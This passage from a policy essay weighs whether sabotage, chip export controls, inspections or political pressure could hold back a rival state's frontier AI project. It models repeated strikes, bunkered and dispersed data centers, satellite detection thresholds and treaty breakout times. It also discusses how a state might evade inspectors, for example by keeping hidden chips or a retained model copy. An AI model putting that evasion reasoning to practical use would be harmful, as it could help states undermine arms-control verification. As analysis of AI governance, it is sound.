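To hold a bombed AI project back for long, an attacker would have to strike again, cut off its chip supply, send in inspectors or persuade the project's government to give up. Cutting off chips could work well against an isolated project, but none of these methods looks reliable against a large project with friendly suppliers.

### The dispute over sabotage

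Wildeford and Delaney doubt that mutual sabotage would work, partly because the victim can rebuild or move its training. They also doubt that states would dare to carry out the threat. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could fear nuclear retaliation even for hacking an American AI project.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, though they don't estimate how long a bombed project would take to rebuild. A state could start with mild interference and escalate each time its rival carried on. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked, which would leave less for research. If it fortified its sites and refused to talk, other states would know it was determined to race and could consider harsher steps. This argument depends on the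 attacker being able to keep increasing the pressure.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that MAIM has trouble with most of them.

| Condition | How MAIM does, according to MIRI |
|---|---|
| A state can't do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line | Fully automated AI research, the suggested line, comes so late that rivals would have little time to act |
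| Rivals can monitor the line | Even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do |
| Rivals can explain the line clearly | Progress is gradual, so no single step clearly crosses it |
| The target believes its rivals are able to act | They can probably delay a project but not stop it |
| The target believes its rivals are willing to act | Open attacks could lead to a wider war |
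| The threatened cost is greater than the possible gain | A delay is a small cost if the prize is world dominance |
| The target weighs costs and benefits | Fear of losing a huge investment may restrain it, but fear of a rival may push it on |

MIRI's evidence that sabotage only delays AI projects comes partly from war games. Players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept making progress at a slower pace. The essay's author had never seen even missile strikes stop AI development in a game, but called this a limited sample. The evidence is also weak because the people who design and run such games have to decide how fast a damaged project recovers.

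MIRI would rather draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centers. Rivals could then see a violation sooner, and the violator would have less to rebuild with. But the world would have to give up some of AI's benefits for a time.

### What Delaney's 25% means

Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that the threat or use of sabotage will slow AI development by at least six months. He gets this by multiplying three probabilities. He thinks it 70% likely that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that China will take action that delays American AI by six months or more, and if that happens, 60% likely that the United States will back down to avoid a world war.

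Delaney includes the six-month delay in the second probability, so the first two alone imply a 42% chance of such a delay. That 42% includes a 17% chance that China causes the delay and the United States carries on anyway. The 25% is therefore closer to the chance that sabotage leads the United States to give up the race.

Delaney's estimate covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear explosions high above the United States, so it also isn't the chance that bombing data centers would work. A reader who commented on the essay estimated about 60% for milder sabotage, but only about a 20% chance that China would go as far as direct strikes. These are all personal judgments, and nobody has a record of similar cases to check them against.

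### Striking again

The effect of repeated strikes depends on how often they come. Suppose a project receives five units of chips a month and each strike destroys 60% of what it has installed. With one strike a year, its installed chips eventually climb to 100 units before each strike and fall to 40 after it, averaging 70. With a strike every six months, they climb to 50 and fall to 20, averaging 35.

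A fast-growing project is harder to keep behind. If its stock of chips would otherwise double every nine months, yearly strikes that each destroyed the same share of the stock would eventually leave it about 16 months behind after each attack and four months behind just before the next. After a single strike, the lag would fall to about one month within two years. Repeated strikes therefore stop the project from catching up, but the attacker has to destroy two and a half times as much compute each year as the year before.

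The attacker also has to find the new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller ones are much harder to tell from ordinary commercial buildings. This threshold comes from one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. A project would find it very difficult to hide a rebuilt site with a million H100-equivalents. But a satellite image doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

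The defender would also adapt after each attack. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage might eventually fail because the attacker runs out of methods while the defender improves its protection. This is a bigger problem for hackers than for bombers, since a defender can repair a software flaw once someone has used it. But a defender can also respond to a bombing by adding air defenses, spreading out its chips and keeping its plans more secret.

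A nuclear-armed defender could also retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran could not do when Israel and the United States bombed it again in 2026. Delaney notes that China doesn't seem to have long-range missiles that the United States could recognize as non-nuclear. Any Chinese missile strike on an American data center might therefore look like the start of a nuclear war. If each round of strikes carried a 2% chance of a fatal misunderstanding (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance over ten rounds would be about 18%.

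### Hardened and scattered sites

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state couldn't protect a frontier project by burying it. They say construction could take three to five times as long as on the surface, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling so many chips underground and enlarging the site later would both be difficult. A rival could sabotage the work during the extra years of construction or threaten something else the state values.

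Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. A large surface site can take two years to build, so an underground one would take an estimated six to ten. The largest sites have been growing so fast that a hall designed for today's biggest cluster would be small by the time it opened.

The cost of rebuilding underground may be manageable. Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* cites Larry Hall, the owner of a company that sells bunker space, who says that underground data centers hardened against nuclear attack cost more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States. At that price, a campus of four million square feet, which could hold about a million H100-equivalents if built on the surface, would cost at least $8 billion, or about a quarter of the cost of the chips. Hall's figure may not allow for removing a gigawatt of heat from underground, but a rich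 government could afford several times as much.

After Iran's attacks, the United Arab Emirates is considering both hardening and dispersing a five-gigawatt AI campus. The campus was to cover 26 square kilometers, but sources in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) say the first gigawatt will go ahead with extra protection and the rest will probably be spread over several places. Officials are also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, putting some buildings underground, and housing the most sensitive data inside mountains. Reuters couldn't find out how the changes would affect the cost or the schedule, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

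Dispersal avoids the years of digging that a bunker requires. If the UAE divided five gigawatts equally among ten sites, losing one would eliminate a tenth of its capacity, and an attacker would have to get through ten sets of defenses to destroy it all. The main disadvantage is that large training runs would depend on fast links between the sites. Reinforced concrete may also be enough to stop drones like the ones that hit Amazon, even if it wouldn't stop the hypersonic missiles that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

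Hendrycks and colleagues would like states to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. Delaney points out that people who want the United States to win the race should favor fortification instead. Protection could also make bombing more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became immune to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

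### Cutting off new chips

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system for controlling the supply of AI chips. Governments would follow every new chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored data center. They would normally block chips, and the machines that make them, from going anywhere else, and would shut down any chip factory they couldn't track. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is technically feasible because so few companies make the chips, the memory and the manufacturing equipment. They don't assess whether governments and companies would accept it.

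Only a few governments would have to agree, mainly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and China, which has its own chip industry. For the most advanced chips, one government could do a great deal alone, because a buyer could rarely replace memory withheld by South Korea or processors withheld by Taiwan.

Existing chips are harder to control, because anyone who has some can sell them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that link about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a known owner. They expect further work to trace much of the rest, but think about a million will remain unaccounted for.

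For an isolated project, chip controls could decide whether it ever recovers. Suppose it has 20,000 chips, loses 18,000 in a strike and can smuggle in 1,000 a month. It would need a year and a half to replace them. If better tracking cuts smuggling to 200 a month, it would need seven and a half years, by which time the first replacements would be badly out of date. The strike and the controls work much better together than either does alone, because the project can't quickly replace what it loses.

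Export controls have less effect on a country with its own chip factories. Other governments could stop selling China finished chips, but Huawei would keep making tens of thousands of H100-equivalents a month. Those governments could slow Huawei's growth by withholding memory and manufacturing equipment. Barnett and Scher warn that more countries may eventually make their own AI chips, which would weaken such controls everywhere.

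The United States is in the strongest position because it is one of the countries that would impose the controls. An enemy could cut off its supply only by attacking or blockading the factories in Asia, or by persuading Taiwan and South Korea to stop selling to their main protector.

### Inspectors and warning time

A settlement after a strike could require the country to admit inspectors, as Iraq had to in 1991. Under an AI agreement, the inspectors would mainly monitor the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that keeps all AI chips in monitored buildings. It uses cameras, meters on the power and network connections, and checks that repeat some of the declared work. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they could have the power switched off.

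Some of these checks would take a long time to set up. To repeat another country's work, inspectors would need a data center that both sides trusted, and each side might suspect the other of tampering with the chips there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that solving this could take years of collaboration. Counting chips and turning them off could start much sooner.

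Inspectors would also have trouble confirming that a state had deleted its trained models. Barnett and Scher see this problem with an agreement under which countries delete their most dangerous AI systems. A state could delete a thousand copies of a model and keep one on a disk. If that model could do AI research by itself, the state might need few chips to get ahead again.

Barnett and Scher use "compute breakout time" to mean the breakout time for a specific forbidden activity, such as secretly making AI chips or training a banned model. A cap on chips lengthens it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare treaty proposals that would ban training runs above a certain size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table shows how long a run at either end of that range would take on chips outside the inspectors' control. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and the calculation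 assumes that training uses 40% of that.

| H100s outside inspectors' control | Run of 10^24 operations | Run of 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | About 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

The top row shows why Scher and colleagues chose a cap as low as 16 H100s. Their draft forbids training runs above 10^24 operations, and an unmonitored group of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach that limit.

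Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100s and the dangerous run takes 10^27 operations, which would keep those chips busy for about 290 days. If inspectors need three months to notice and other governments need two more to agree on a response, the governments still have more than four months to act before the run ends. A year later, better methods have cut the required computation to a third, and the same chips can finish in 96 days, before the governments have agreed on a response.

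To keep the original warning time, the agreement would have to lower the cap from 100,000 chips to about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. By then the cap would be close to the size below which satellites can't reliably detect a data center. Limits on research into better methods would let the cap fall more slowly, but they would be harder to enforce than limits on chips.

The warning time also shrinks if countries keep adding chips during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that stop improving their AI while their compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly broke the agreement at the start of the pause, it would catch up with the leader in 12 months. If it waited a year to break the agreement, catching up would take 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7 months. A monitoring system that took ten months to find a violation would be fast enough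 at first but too slow after a year.

Under the same model, inspectors could deter cheating without catching every violation. In its main example, honoring the pause is worth 2.5 to a country, getting away with cheating 3.2, and an open race 1. If the other side has a 32% chance of finding out in time and restarting the race, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, so the country gains nothing by it. These values are illustrative. Even with that chance of being caught, a country that cheated would succeed about two times in three, and a leader who believed the country's survival was at stake might accept those odds.

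### Would the government give up?

A strike could convince a government that continuing isn't worth the risk. Delaney thinks the United States might back down because its public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. He also expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would be willing to limit its own AI development in return. He thinks the United States would probably escalate if China bombed it while continuing to build AI.

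A state may also have reasons to defy its attackers. Critics at RAND, to whom Hendrycks and Khoja respond, point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it destroyed. So it may see little reason to stop before an attack, and it may still hope to recover after one. Wildeford and Delaney note that leaders may also fear looking weak if they give in to blackmail.

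The closest evidence on motives comes from the Gulf. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran meant its strikes on Amazon to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans, and that it failed. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that state-backed Emirati companies kept working on the large AI campus and took extra steps to protect workers at the height of the war. Some private developers paused projects in the region, so the attacks seem to have worried investors more than the government. But the UAE wasn't racing to build superintelligence, and a government whose own leading project had been bombed might react much more strongly.

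Delaney expects the American government to get more involved in AI if China attacks. If the government took over the damaged project, public money and first claim on other companies' chips could give it more compute than it had before the attack. A takeover would help a Chinese project less, and an isolated one least, because even an unlimited budget doesn't end a shortage of chips.
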